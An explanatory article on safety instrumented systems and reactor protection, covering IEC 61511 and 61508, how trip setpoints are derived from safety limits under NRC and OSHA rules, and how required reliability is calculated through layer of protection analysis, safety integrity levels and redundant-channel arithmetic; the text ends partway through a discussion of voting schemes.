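# Safety interlocks and safe operating limits in automated process plants

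## How a plant's controls and its protective system divide the work

Chemical plants, oil refineries and power stations run largely under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows, and computers compare the readings with production targets and adjust valves and motors to match. Engineers call this equipment the basic process control system, or controller for short. Where a process could injure people if it went out of control, engineers add a second set of equipment, the protective system, which almost never has to act. It measures a few quantities and shuts down the process, or the dangerous part of it, if one of them crosses a limit that people set in advance. Chemical engineers call it a safety instrumented system, and nuclear engineers call it a reactor protection system. A plant's safe operating limits are the upper and lower values between which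 it may run, and together they form its safe operating envelope.

A controller may handle hundreds of measurements at once, and engineers retune it as products and raw materials change, whereas a protective system does a few simple things and seldom changes. With a protective system in place, engineers have to show that it will act when the controller goes wrong, rather than that the controller will never go wrong. This is a much smaller job, though still not an easy one.

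Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61511, a standard the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 2003. A second edition has since replaced the first, but a copy of the first is openly available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1:2003* (2009).

### A reactor that overheats

Suppose one liquid flows slowly into another in a stirred vessel, and the two react and give off heat. Water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. The reaction runs best at 80 °C (all figures in this example are illustrative). A sensor measures the temperature, and a controller continually makes small corrections, such as opening the cooling valve a little further when the reading drifts above 80 °C.

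Now the cooling-water pump stops. The controller opens the valve fully, but this has no effect because no water is flowing. The reaction produces heat at a rate that rises roughly exponentially with temperature, doubling every 10 °C by a common rule of thumb. Even a working jacket removes heat only in proportion to the temperature difference between the vessel's contents and the water. Above a certain temperature, the reaction therefore produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it, even if cooling is restored. The temperature then runs away, the liquid boils or decomposes into gas, and the pressure rises.

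At 90 °C an alarm sounds in the control room. An operator may have a few minutes to work out the cause, start a standby pump or shut the feed by hand. If the operator does not act in time, the protective system trips the reactor at 100 °C. Without needing anyone's approval, it closes the feed valve and opens a line from a separate emergency cooling supply. The trip must be complete within the process safety time, which is the time from the start of the deviation to the harmful event if nothing intervenes.

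If the trip also fails, or comes too late to stop the material already in the vessel from reacting, the pressure rises until it opens a relief valve at 8 bar. A spring usually holds the valve's disc shut, and the pressure pushes it open without any wiring or software. Venting the contents to a catch tank keeps the vessel from bursting but does not stop the runaway reaction.

Engineers call each of these defences a protection layer, which the Bureau of Indian Standards text defines as "any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation". This definition covers even the size of the vessel and the plant's emergency plan. A diagram in the same text arranges the layers outwards from the process: control and monitoring, prevention (alarms with an operator's response, automatic trips, mechanical devices), mitigation of a release, evacuation of the plant, and an emergency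 broadcast to the neighbours. The design of the process comes before all of these. A smaller vessel or a more dilute feed might leave too little energy in the reactor to burst it, so the reactor would need less protection.

The layers are useful only to the extent that they fail independently, and ordinary problems can make them fail together. For example, the standard requires designers to consider whether the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the protective system's sensors.

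### The three parts of a safety function

A safety function is a complete protective action with three parts. The sensor measures the process, the logic solver determines whether the measurement requires action, and the final element physically carries out that action. The final element is usually a valve with its actuator, but sometimes a motor or the switchgear that feeds it. In the example, a temperature transmitter sends its reading to a logic solver, which closes the feed valve if the reading is above 100 °C. If a part with no spare fails, such as a valve that sticks, the function fails, however reliable the other parts are.

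The decision logic is deliberately simple. A logic solver can consist of electrical relays, electronic circuits or a programmable computer, and some are pneumatic or hydraulic. Engineers normally write the application program for a programmable solver in a restricted language, such as ladder diagrams or function blocks, which offers a fixed set of operations to combine. According to *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means for the process industry* (Derbyshire, 2016), the second edition does not cover programs in general-purpose languages, and developers who write function blocks in such a language must follow the software part of a stricter parent standard, IEC 61508.

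Nearly all safety functions in process plants work on demand, where a demand is an occasion when the process needs the protective system to act. If such a function breaks, it causes no harm until the process or the controller also fails, but the fault can stay hidden until then. When a controller fails, the product usually drifts off target and someone notices. A feed valve that has seized open looks the same as a working one until it has to close. Plants therefore run periodic proof tests, which exercise the sensor, the logic and the final element to find faults that ordinary running does not reveal. Other safety functions control the process continuously, so their failure alone is enough to create the danger. The 2003 text describes these as rare in the process industries and treats each as a special case.

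### Trips, interlocks and the safe state

A trip is an automatic shutdown action that starts when a measured value crosses its setting. An interlock is logic that blocks an action until certain conditions hold. On the example reactor, an interlock might keep the feed valve shut until the stirrer is turning and cooling water is flowing, whatever the operator or controller commands. The trip at 100 °C interrupts an operation already under way. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 defines neither word, and people in plants often use "interlock" for both. One piece of equipment can do both jobs. After a trip has closed the feed valve, the logic keeps the valve closed until the temperature has fallen and someone has reset the system. Under the standard, once the protective system has put the process in a safe state, the process stays there until a reset, unless the designers have specified otherwise.

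The formal definition of a safe state ("state of the process when safety is achieved") is close to circular, so the rules around it are more useful. Designers must define the safe state separately for each safety function. On the reactor, the feed valve is safe when shut and the emergency cooling valve is safe when open. Designers must also look for states that are safe individually but dangerous together, as when several vessels relieve into the same flare system at once and overload it. Some safe states last only as long as equipment keeps working. After the feed is shut off, for example, the unreacted liquid already in the vessel may need cooling for hours.

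Most trips are designed to act when power is lost, which engineers call "de-energise to trip". On the reactor's feed line, compressed air holds the valve open against a spring, and a small electrically operated valve keeps the air in while current flows through its coil. To trip the reactor, the logic solver cuts the current, the air escapes and the spring closes the feed valve. A severed cable, a blown fuse or a burst air line has the same result. Many faults in the protective system therefore cause a shutdown that everyone notices. If the trip needed power or air to act, these faults would disable it without anyone knowing. The drawback of de-energising to trip is the spurious trip, a shutdown when no dangerous condition exists, which loses production and puts the plant through an extra stop and restart.

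Some protective actions, such as starting an electric pump, need electricity and so cannot work this way. Under the 2003 text, if equipment does not go to the safe state on loss of power, its designers must monitor the circuit for breaks, provide a backup supply such as a battery, and ensure that a loss of power is detected.

### Dropping the control rods

A nuclear power reactor divides the work in the same way. Its control rods contain material that absorbs neutrons, so pushing them into the core slows the chain reaction and pulling them out lets it speed up. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, the controller moves some of the rods in small steps to hold power and coolant temperature at their targets. The reactor protection system separately measures quantities such as neutron level, coolant pressure and coolant flow, commonly through four parallel channels, and acts when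 at least two of them read beyond the trip setting.

The protective system acts by opening circuit breakers. Electromagnetic latches hold the control rods above the core, so when the breakers cut the current, the latches release and the rods fall in under their own weight within a few seconds. As with the feed valve, a power failure on that circuit has the same effect as a deliberate trip. In boiling-water reactors the rods enter from below, so stored water pressure drives them up.

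Inserting the rods stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive products of fission continue to decay and release heat. Just after shutdown, this heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power. It falls over hours and days, and the core needs cooling throughout. A tripped power reactor is therefore an example of a safe state that depends on continued action, and the protection system has functions separate from the rods that start emergency cooling.

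### The two standards and their editions

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on active systems working when needed. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment in any industry and sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels according to how reliable they must be. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* lists versions derived for particular industries, including IEC 61511 for the process industries, IEC 61513 for nuclear power plants, and others for machinery and cars. Now that these exist, makers of sensors and logic solvers are among the main users of IEC 61508 itself. IEC 61511 is the standard used by companies that design, assemble and run protective systems in chemicals, refining, oil and gas production, paper-making and non-nuclear power generation.

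The parts of IEC 61508 first came out between 1998 and 2000, and a second edition followed in 2010. IEC 61511 first came out in 2003. Its second edition, published in 2016 and amended in August 2017 (IEC, 2017), is still current. The complete set that IEC (2026) put on sale in February 2026 contains this amended edition, although the set's label, "IEC 61511:2026", could easily be mistaken for that of a new edition.

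Derbyshire, a safety engineer writing just before the second edition appeared, found that the method of identifying hazards and assessing risks was unchanged from 2003. The largest changes he found concern plants already in operation. Companies must now repeat a formal safety assessment periodically during operation, whereas previously only the assessment before start-up was compulsory. They must also set a maximum time that a safety function may stay bypassed, and assess the protective system's exposure to cyber attack.

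The third edition of IEC 61508 has not yet been published, so the 2010 edition still applies. IEC registered the final draft of Part 2, on hardware and systems, in May 2026, and voting on Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027. The new Part 1 clarifies how artificial intelligence, as a class of software, falls within its scope. According to the project summary, however, the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis, with references to outside guidance for the rest.

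### What people decide, and when

IEC 61511 covers a protective system from the first hazard study to decommissioning. People exercise almost all of their judgement before or after the system acts.

For the example reactor, a team first asks what could go wrong, how often and how badly. The team then decides how much of the risk each layer should remove and which layers need to be automatic. Engineers write a specification for every safety function, giving its safe state, trip setting, response time, expected demand rate, proof test interval and acceptable number of spurious trips. They design the system to these specifications, install it, and test it on site, including how it behaves when electricity or compressed air fails. Before any hazardous material arrives, an assessment team checks all of this work. At least one senior member of the team must come from outside the design project.

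During operation, the protective system acts without human approval. Operators still answer the alarms, and the standard calls for a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that bypasses the logic solver and works directly on the final elements. If designers make a person's action part of a safety function, they must quantify that person's reliability and include it in the calculation, as they would for a valve.

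After the protective system acts, the plant's staff have to examine what it did. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, they monitor the cause of each demand, the action that followed, the cause of every false trip, and any equipment failure revealed by a test or a real demand. They also compare the actual demand rate with the rate assumed in the hazard study. If the assumed rate was one cooling failure in ten years and the reactor has tripped on cooling failure twice since January, the required reliability was probably based on too low a demand rate.

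Before anyone changes a trip setting in the protective system, someone must analyse how the change would affect safety, and the work must be authorised. Suppose the production manager wants to raise the setting from 100 °C to 105 °C to reduce false trips. If the analysis shows an effect on safety, the proposal goes back to the earliest stage of the system's life cycle that it affects, which for a trip setting can mean reopening the hazard study.

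## How the limits and trip settings are chosen

Whether the production manager can safely have 105 °C depends on how the engineers chose 100 °C. They start from the damage they want to prevent and work back towards normal operating conditions, leaving a margin for the time a trip takes and for instrument error. The most detailed public account of this procedure comes from the nuclear industry, which names each value in the calculation.

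### The American rule for reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's power reactors. Its rule on trip settings, section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36), requires every operating licence to include technical specifications, which are binding limits derived from the plant's safety analysis (eCFR, *Technical specifications*).

A nuclear reactor's safety limits are bounds on important process variables. Staying within them protects the physical barriers that keep radioactive material in, such as the metal tubes around the fuel. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the owner must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and investigate the cause. The owner may not restart it without the Commission's permission.

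The technical specifications also contain "limiting safety system settings", which govern the automatic trips. Where such a setting protects a safety limit, the owner must choose a value at which the trip will bring the plant back under control before it passes that limit. The trip must therefore start early enough to allow for instrument error and the time the rods or valves take to act.

The rule does not say how early that is. The NRC's staff describe an acceptable method in Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (current Revision 4, 2021). ("Setpoint" is the nuclear industry's usual word for a trip setting.) Owners may use another method if they can justify it. The guide is short because it endorses an industry standard, ANSI/ISA 67.04.01-2018, published by the International Society of Automation (ISA).

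### From the safety limit to the number in the instrument

In an example with invented figures, a pressure vessel would start to fail somewhere above 20 bar. Nobody knows exactly where, so the engineers set the safety limit at 20.0 bar, where they are confident the vessel will hold. In the fastest accident they have analysed, the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a second. The protective system needs 10 seconds to stop the rise after detecting the high pressure.

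During those 10 seconds the pressure rises another 1.0 bar, so the trip has to start by 19.0 bar. This is the analytical limit, the value at which the accident analysis assumes the trip starts.

With a perfect instrument, the engineers could enter 19.0. A real one has errors, and they allow for three of them:

- 0.2 bar for random error in the sensor's reading during an accident
- 0.1 bar for how closely a technician can adjust the setting
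- 0.2 bar for drift, the gradual change in an instrument between calibrations

Independent random errors rarely all reach their largest values in the same direction at once, so the engineers calculate the total loop uncertainty as the square root of the sum of the squared errors: √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.3 bar. Simply adding the errors would give 0.5 bar. If an error always acts in the same direction, the engineers add it in full.

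Subtracting 0.3 from 19.0 gives a limiting setpoint of 18.7 bar, the highest setting they can justify. They may enter 18.6 bar to stay a little below it.

| Value | Pressure (bar) | How the engineers obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | 20.0 | Pressure at which they are confident the vessel holds |
| Analytical limit | 19.0 | Safety limit minus the rise while the trip takes effect |
| Limiting setpoint | 18.7 | Analytical limit minus total loop uncertainty |
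| Actual setting | 18.6 | Limiting setpoint minus any margin the plant adds |
| Top of normal running | 17.5 | Highest pressure that production requires |

These numbers are reliable only if the accident analysis is. If the worst accident raised the pressure by 0.2 bar a second, the analytical limit would fall to 18.0 bar and the limiting setpoint to 17.7 bar, barely above normal running pressure. Analysts who missed that accident would see nothing wrong with 18.6 bar.

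### Tripping on a different quantity

The example is simpler than most reactor trips because pressure both triggers the trip and is the quantity with the safety limit. In a pressurised-water reactor, the fuel temperature must stay within limits, but present-generation plants cannot measure it. NRC staff explained the usual solution in draft replies to comments, later released among NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*. The protective system trips on quantities it can measure, and the safety analysis shows that the fuel will stay cool enough if those trips start by their analytical limits.

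According to an anonymous commenter in NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021), analysts assume that a protective action starts when one quantity, such as the coolant temperature, reaches a certain value, and that the action takes a certain time. They calculate the most extreme value that every other quantity then reaches, and compare those extremes with the safety limits. The commenter wanted the guide to explain this because the standard's diagram shows the safety limit and the analytical limit on a single scale. The NRC replied that the diagram was only illustrative and left the guide unchanged.

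When the two quantities differ, analysts have to find the analytical limit by trial rather than by subtraction. They run the accident model with a trial value and adjust it until all the safety limits hold. The result also depends on the state of the plant when the accident starts, so 10 CFR 50.36 requires the technical specifications to restrict the starting conditions that the analysts assume as well.

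### How much error to allow for

When an engineer allows 0.2 bar for an instrument error, that figure is a statistical estimate from limited data. The 2018 standard calls for the allowance for each random error to meet the 95/95 criterion, which means the engineer must be 95 per cent confident that the allowance covers at least 95 per cent of all errors of that kind.

If the engineer knew the spread of the errors exactly, and they followed the usual bell curve, a band of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average would cover 95 per cent of them. A small sample can underestimate the spread, so the engineer has to widen the band. Instead of 1.96, standard statistical tables give a multiplier of about 3.4 for ten measurements and 2.2 for a hundred. If the data are too limited for this method, the standard allows a cautious upper estimate, as long as the engineer documents the reasons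 for it.

According to another commenter in the NRC document, the first revision of the guide identified drift of trip settings beyond their permitted limits as the abnormal occurrence that utilities reported most often between January 1972 and June 1973. NRC staff note that even after plants set up formal programmes for calculating their settings, some found that the settings in their calibration procedures did not match their engineering calculations.

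Engineers also disagree about how to project drift forward. Suppose a sensor's manufacturer quotes drift of 0.25 per cent of the sensor's range over six months, and the plant calibrates it every 24 months. The total is 1 per cent if the sensor keeps drifting the same way, but the root-sum-square is 0.5 per cent if each six months' drift is independent of the last. Industry engineers complained that straight-line projection over long intervals gives unrealistically large errors. NRC staff replied in their draft responses that using the smaller figure requires evidence that the drift is random from one period to the next. The 2021 guide recounts this disagreement without choosing a formula.

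Digital equipment removes some of these errors because a number stored in software does not drift. The sensor still drifts, however, and converting its continuous signal to digital values adds small rounding and timing errors.

### Seconds for a trip, minutes for an operator

If the hypothetical vessel is at 17.5 bar when the accident begins, the pressure reaches the safety limit after 25 seconds. This is the process safety time if harm is assumed to begin at the safety limit. With an accurate instrument, the trip starts 11 seconds after the accident begins, at 18.6 bar, and takes effect 10 seconds later, at 19.6 bar. If the instrument doesn't trip until the analytical limit, the response takes the full 25 seconds. Many companies want a larger margin, and a common rule of thumb is that the safety function should take no more than half the process safety time.

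An alarm set at 18.0 bar would sound 5 seconds into the accident. If closing a valve by hand also takes 10 seconds to have an effect, the operator would have 10 seconds to notice the alarm, work out what it means, rule out a faulty sensor, choose the right response and act. Engineers in the process industries commonly want at least ten minutes before they count on an operator's response to an alarm, so they could not count on it for this vessel.

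In a slower process, a competent operator might well fix the fault before the trip acts. If the pressure rose at 0.1 bar a minute, the same rise would take 25 minutes, and an operator who heard the alarm at 18.0 bar would have 20 minutes before the pressure reached the safety limit.

The American rule, 10 CFR 50.36, calls for automatic protective action in reactors, but for plants that reprocess used nuclear fuel, the corresponding passage in the eCFR allows the action to be "either automatic or manual", provided that it corrects the situation before the safety limit is exceeded.

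### Checking the setting at calibration

Trip settings drift between calibrations. At each calibration, the technician feeds the instrument a known signal, records the value at which it trips (the as-found value), and adjusts the setting if necessary. The setting after any adjustment is the as-left value.

Many plants compare the as-found value with an allowable value, which is the least safe reading that still gives adequate protection. The allowable value must leave room for errors that don't appear in a test under calm conditions. In the example, the 0.2 bar sensor error appears only in an accident, so the allowable value could be 19.0 − 0.2 = 18.8 bar. Methods for calculating the allowable value vary, and the NRC has rejected one common version as not cautious enough.

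An allowable value limits drift in only one direction. If the technician left the setting at 18.6 bar and now finds it at 18.3, the vessel would trip sooner than intended, so the setting is still within the allowable value. But it has moved by 0.3 bar when the engineers expected at most 0.2, so the instrument may be failing.

The 2021 guide therefore uses the as-found tolerance as its benchmark. This is a band on both sides of the expected value, here 18.4 to 18.8 bar. If the instrument is outside the band, the plant must assess whether it is working properly before returning it to service.

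A narrow band is the cautious choice for this test. An engineer who overestimates drift gets a safer trip setting but also a wider band, which a faulty instrument may pass. An unissued 2015 draft of the guide, also in NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*, proposed a band that would contain 95 per cent of the movements of healthy instruments. About one healthy instrument in twenty would then prompt an unnecessary investigation, which the drafters thought reasonable.

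### The dispute over 5 per cent and 2.5 per cent

Even a properly calculated setting leaves a small chance that an instrument trips beyond the analytical limit. If an allowance of 0.3 bar covers 95 per cent of errors and the errors are symmetrical, half of the remaining 5 per cent make the trip early and half make it late. An instrument set at exactly 18.7 bar therefore has a 2.5 per cent chance of tripping above the limit of 19.0 bar.

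The NRC's staff used this reasoning in a draft revision of the guide, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), and the industry objected. Hutchins (2014) wrote *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141* for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's policy organisation. He argued that the established figure was 5 per cent and that the NRC had already approved a method based on it.

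The industry's method considers only errors that delay the trip, because the pressure approaches the limit from one side. On a bell curve, 5 per cent of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so the margin can shrink from 1.96 standard deviations to 1.645. For the invented vessel, this would raise the limiting setpoint from 18.70 to 18.75 bar.

The reactor supplier GE Hitachi argued in 2014, in objections included in the NRC comment document, that the wider margin would hardly improve the chance of a timely trip but could noticeably increase spurious trips. Its licensed safety analyses already assumed 95 per cent. NuScale, another reactor designer, pointed out in comments attached to those of Hutchins that safety analyses already contain a lot of caution. For example, an analysis of cooling water may combine the most demanding accident with a failed component, a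 worn pump, a fouled heat exchanger and the hottest weather. NuScale argued that refining small instrument errors on top of this takes engineers away from more important work.

NRC staff answered these points around 2015 in the draft replies, which the agency never issued and which have no regulatory standing. They said 2.5 per cent followed from the industry's own standard and had never been a target. The standard puts the limiting setpoint a full total loop uncertainty away from the analytical limit. The staff accepted that the analyses contain extra margin, but said that nobody had measured it and that a plant might behave quite differently outside the conditions the analysts had studied.

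NRC staff also informally estimated how much the choice matters in a protective system with four channels, any two of which can trip the reactor. They found that moving from 2.5 to 5 per cent makes a late trip about 7.85 times as likely. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. The trip is late only if at least three of the four channels are late. If each channel has a chance p of being late, the probability of a late trip is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, which is about 1 in 2,100 for p = 5 per cent and about 1 in 16,300 for p = 2.5 per cent.

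A nearly eightfold increase in the chance of a late trip is large for a gain of 0.05 bar, though both chances are small and a slightly late trip does not necessarily cause damage. The calculation also assumes that the four channels' errors are independent. If heat from the accident shifted all four sensors' readings in the same direction, both calculated chances would be too low, and the difference between 2.5 and 5 per cent would probably matter less than the shared error.

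The NRC abandoned the 2014 draft, and ISA revised its standard. The 2021 guide endorses the new version and gives neither figure. In its published replies, the NRC said that 95/95 for each channel, together with redundant channels, gives reasonable assurance of protection. The 2014 draft's principal author formally disagreed with two aspects of its replacement, but the agency concluded no change was necessary. The 2018 standard still subtracts the full total loop uncertainty from the analytical limit, according to a commenter who quoted it. With symmetrical errors and a two-sided band, this again gives 2.5 per cent.

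### Written limits in chemical plants

Chemical plants in the United States have a corresponding duty under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119. The rule applies to processes that hold more than a specified quantity of certain toxic or reactive chemicals, and generally to those with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gas or liquid.

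Employers must write down safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and evaluate the consequences of going outside them. The operating procedures must describe these consequences and the steps for avoiding or correcting a deviation. Operators therefore have to know each limit's value and the reason for it.

For the reactor that overheats, the safe temperature limits might be 70 and 110 °C (again invented). Above 110 °C the reaction could run away, so the operator should stop the feed and start emergency cooling. Below 70 °C the reaction slows while the feed continues, so unreacted liquid builds up. If the vessel later warms, all of that liquid can react at once. If the reactor gets too cold, the operator should therefore stop the feed before heating it.

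Companies choose their own methods under the OSHA rule, which does not require an analytical limit or a 95/95 calculation. The reasoning from the pressure vessel still applies. Suppose the temperature can rise another 6 °C before the trip takes effect, and the thermometer may read 2 °C low. The highest justifiable setting is then 110 − 6 − 2 = 102 °C, so the existing 100 °C is acceptable but the manager's 105 °C is too high.

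### The price of a tight setting

If safety were the only concern, engineers could set the trip just above the normal operating pressure. The plant would then shut down whenever the pressure fluctuated or a sensor drifted slightly. Each of these spurious trips reduces output, and operators who see many of them may come to distrust the real ones.

The allowance for error can by itself push a trip setting into the range of normal operation. Several commenters told the NRC that strict 95/95 estimates from small samples could do this to some settings. In a 2015 draft, the NRC staff told plants to keep the full allowance and fix the cause by installing more accurate equipment, calibrating more often or measuring in a different way.

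On the hypothetical vessel, it makes more sense to improve the valve first than the sensor. A perfect instrument would raise the limiting setpoint by 0.3 bar, from 18.7 to 19.0. Cutting the response time from 10 seconds to 5 would raise it by 0.5 bar, to 19.2, with the same instruments. Either change would widen the plant's operating range without bringing it closer to the safety limit.

More accurate instruments can be worth money because they let a plant run closer to its limits. A commenter in the NRC document listed more than twenty American nuclear stations that were allowed to raise their power by between 1.3 and 1.7 per cent after fitting a more precise flow meter. The reactors had been running below their analysed power partly to allow for measurement error, and a smaller error let them use some of that margin. The same commenter said that the NRC refused a request from the LaSalle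 station in 2006. Its owner wanted to raise the permitted temperature of its cooling water from 100 to 101.5 °F and proposed better thermometers to justify the change, but the NRC was not satisfied that they were accurate enough. Neither case concerns a trip setting, but both involve the same trade-off between measurement error and room to operate.

Adding a safety margin to a figure can also do harm when a person has to act on it. NuScale argued that emergency procedures should use best estimates, because figures with large margins could lead operators to intervene too soon. NRC staff accepted in draft replies that best estimates might be appropriate for some of these figures.

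### Who approves a change

At an American nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve any change to a setting in the technical specifications. According to NRC material, the specifications become an attachment to the operating licence once the Commission has approved them, so the owner requests a change by applying for a licence amendment.

The NRC guide describes another route for owners who expect to make many changes. They can ask the NRC to approve a setpoint control programme, including the method for calculating settings. They can then move the settings out of the technical specifications and revise them without a new amendment each time, as long as they follow the approved method. The plant's own engineers are responsible for applying the method correctly.

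At a chemical plant, the company approves changes to its own limits and trip settings. The OSHA rule requires it to have a written procedure for managing changes to equipment, technology and operating procedures. Before making a change, the company must consider the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. It must also inform and train the affected workers before they run the changed process. OSHA can inspect the records afterwards and penalise a company that skipped these steps, but it does not approve individual settings in advance. The employer decides who signs, and the rule does not bar the production manager from doing so.

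## How reliable a trip must be, and how that is calculated

A trip with the right setting still fails if its valve has stuck or its sensor has frozen. Engineers set a limit on the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that a safety function does not act when it is needed. The limit depends on how often the function is needed, what other protection the plant has and how bad the accident would be.

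### Layer of protection analysis

Analysts often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to find the required PFD. The analyst picks one accident and estimates how often the fault that starts it occurs. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by the PFD of each independent protection layer to get the frequency of the accident, and compares the result with a frequency the company considers tolerable.

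Take the reactor that overheats, again with invented figures. Once in 10 years, on average, a fault in the controller lets in too much feed and the reaction runs away. The relief valve fails to protect the vessel on one occasion in 100, a PFD of 0.01. The company will tolerate a burst vessel 5 times in a million years. With no trip, the vessel would burst at a rate of

0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

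This is once in 1,000 years, or 200 times too often. The trip has to make up the difference:

required PFD = 0.000005 ÷ 0.001 = 0.005

So the trip may fail on at most one demand in 200. The target of 5 in a million years is a chance of 1 in 200,000 in any one year, or about 1 in 6,700 over a plant's 30-year working life.

The required PFD depends on which causes and safeguards the analyst includes. If the cooling pump also stops once in 10 years and causes the same runaway, the two frequencies add up to 0.2 per year and the required PFD halves to 0.0025. If the analyst instead counts the operator's response to the alarm at 90 °C, and that response fails one time in ten, the trip's required PFD rises from 0.005 to 0.05, which is much easier to meet.

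The analyst can't count the alarm as protection if it shares the controller's temperature sensor, because a faulty sensor could both start the runaway and keep the alarm silent. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), the official guidance on the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, rules out sharing the sensor. It also calls for a written procedure for responding to the alarm, a trained operator and enough time to carry out the response.

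Some analysts also multiply by the chance that someone is near the vessel when it bursts. This can be misleading because, as the same guidance points out, some hazards arise only during start-up, when staff are always present, and people come to investigate when a process behaves oddly.

Multiplying the PFDs is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that, on one in 1,000 occasions when they are needed, a deposit from the reacting mixture has both plugged the relief valve and coated the trip's temperature sensor. The vessel would then burst at least once in 10,000 years on average (0.1 × 0.001 per year). This is 20 times the tolerable frequency, and a better logic solver or a second feed valve would not reduce it.

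IEC 61511 leaves the tolerable frequency to companies and regulators. Part 3 describes LOPA and other methods but, according to iTeh Standards' *EN 61511-3:2017* (2017), does not prescribe a reliability level for any particular application. In many countries, a company must also keep adding protection until the cost becomes disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so meeting the tolerable frequency may not be enough.

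### Safety integrity levels

The standard sorts required PFDs into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD.

| Level | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
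| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The reactor's trip has a required PFD of 0.005, which makes it a SIL 2 function. But each SIL covers a tenfold range of PFDs, so a trip with a PFD of 0.009 is also SIL 2, even though it would let the vessel burst almost twice as often as the company accepts. A company that has calculated a required PFD should therefore include it in the specification along with the SIL.

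A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to valve. Manufacturers sell components as suitable for use up to a certain SIL, but a "SIL 3" logic solver does not make a safety function reliable if the valve is unreliable.

SIL 4 functions are rare in process plants. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of the 2003 edition says designers should avoid them where they reasonably can, because such reliability is hard to achieve and maintain. If an analysis shows that SIL 4 is needed, designers should first consider changing the process or adding other protection layers.

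### One channel and its proof test

A channel is a set of parts that can carry out the safety function on its own, here one sensor, one logic solver and one valve. A channel failure is safe if it causes a trip and dangerous if it would prevent one. Automatic diagnostics immediately detect some dangerous failures, such as a sensor signal that drops out of range, and technicians can repair these within hours or days. The rest stay hidden until a proof test or a real demand, and they usually account for most of the PFD. Their rate is called the dangerous undetected failure rate, written λ (lambda).

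Suppose λ is 2 failures per million hours for the whole channel. Just after a successful proof test the channel works. After a further time t, the chance that it has failed is about λt, an approximation that is good while the chance is small. If T is the interval between tests, the chance grows in a straight line from zero to λT and then drops back to zero at the next test. Its average is half the peak:

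PFD = λT ÷ 2

A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests the PFD is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0088, which is above the reactor's target of 0.005. Testing every six months halves the PFD to 0.0044, which meets the target.

The channel has a 1.75 per cent chance of breaking in a given year, and with yearly testing a fault stays hidden for six months on average. The channel is therefore out of action about 0.88 per cent of the time, which matches the earlier result.

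The formula works only if demands are infrequent. If the reactor needed its trip ten times a year, the formula would give 10 × 0.0088 = 0.088 failed trips a year, but the channel breaks only 0.0175 times a year. The first demand after each breakdown would cause an accident and reveal the fault long before the next proof test. For functions with more than about one demand a year, designers therefore normally use a separate set of bands based on dangerous failures per hour. A channel with 2 failures per million hours falls in SIL 1 on that scale, however often technicians test it.

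More frequent testing has drawbacks. A full test closes the feed valve, so either the plant has to stop or technicians have to bypass the valve, and any time in bypass adds to the PFD. A technician may also leave something disconnected after the test.

### Two channels and the causes they share

A company that cannot test twice a year could install a second complete channel and let either one trip the reactor. Engineers call this one-out-of-two voting, or 1oo2. The function then fails only if both channels have failed. If they fail independently, the chance of this at time t is (λt)², and the average over the interval is (λT)² ÷ 3, or 0.0001 with yearly tests, which is about 86 times lower than the average for one channel. The divisor is 3, rather than the 4 that comes from squaring one channel's average of λT ÷ 2, because both channels' chances of having failed rise together between tests.

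No real pair does this well, because a single cause can disable both channels. The seals in both valves may come from the same bad batch, or one technician may miscalibrate both sensors on the same morning. Engineers estimate the share of dangerous failures that affect both channels and call it the common-cause factor, β (beta). With β at 10 per cent, the PFD has two parts:

- independent failures: (0.9 × λT)² ÷ 3 = 0.00008
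- shared failures: 0.1 × λT ÷ 2 = 0.00088

The total is about 0.00096, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the shared causes. The second channel improves the PFD by a factor of 9 instead of 86. Halving β to 5 per cent would reduce the total to 0.00053.

Designers can reduce β by separating the channels physically and building them from different equipment, but some shared causes of failure can remain. For example, two pressure sensors from different manufacturers may still fail together if they connect to the process through the same kind of narrow pipe and the pipes plug.

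Part 6 of IEC 61508 gives a procedure for estimating β, but *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from The 61508 Association, notes that engineers typically take the most cautious value without properly evaluating their own equipment. The PFD calculated for a duplicated trip is then almost directly proportional to a default value. This keeps the result on the safe side, but it also hides any benefit from separating the channels or making them different.

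### Two-out-of-three voting

The second channel also doubles the rate of spurious trips. If each channel gives a false trip signal once in 10 years, a one-out-of-two pair shuts the reactor down needlessly about every 5 years. Requiring both channels to agree (two-out-of-two voting) would remove most of these shutdowns, but then a dangerous failure in either channel could disable the trip.

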